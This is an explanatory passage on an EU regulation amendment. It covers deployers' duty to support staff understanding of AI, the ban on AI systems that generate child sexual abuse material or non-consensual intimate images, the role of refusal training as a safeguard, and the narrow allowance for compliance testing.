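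The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This replaces a stricter duty to ensure that understanding.

The regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals list refusal training among the possible safeguards. Losing that training could therefore matter legally to a company that puts such a system on the market, especially if the system generates images, video or audio.

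A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. The recitals exclude accidental output and lawful uses of a system whose provider failed to add safeguards. They also allow legitimate testing for compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence for it. An auditor therefore has to check that law before trying to generate such material.
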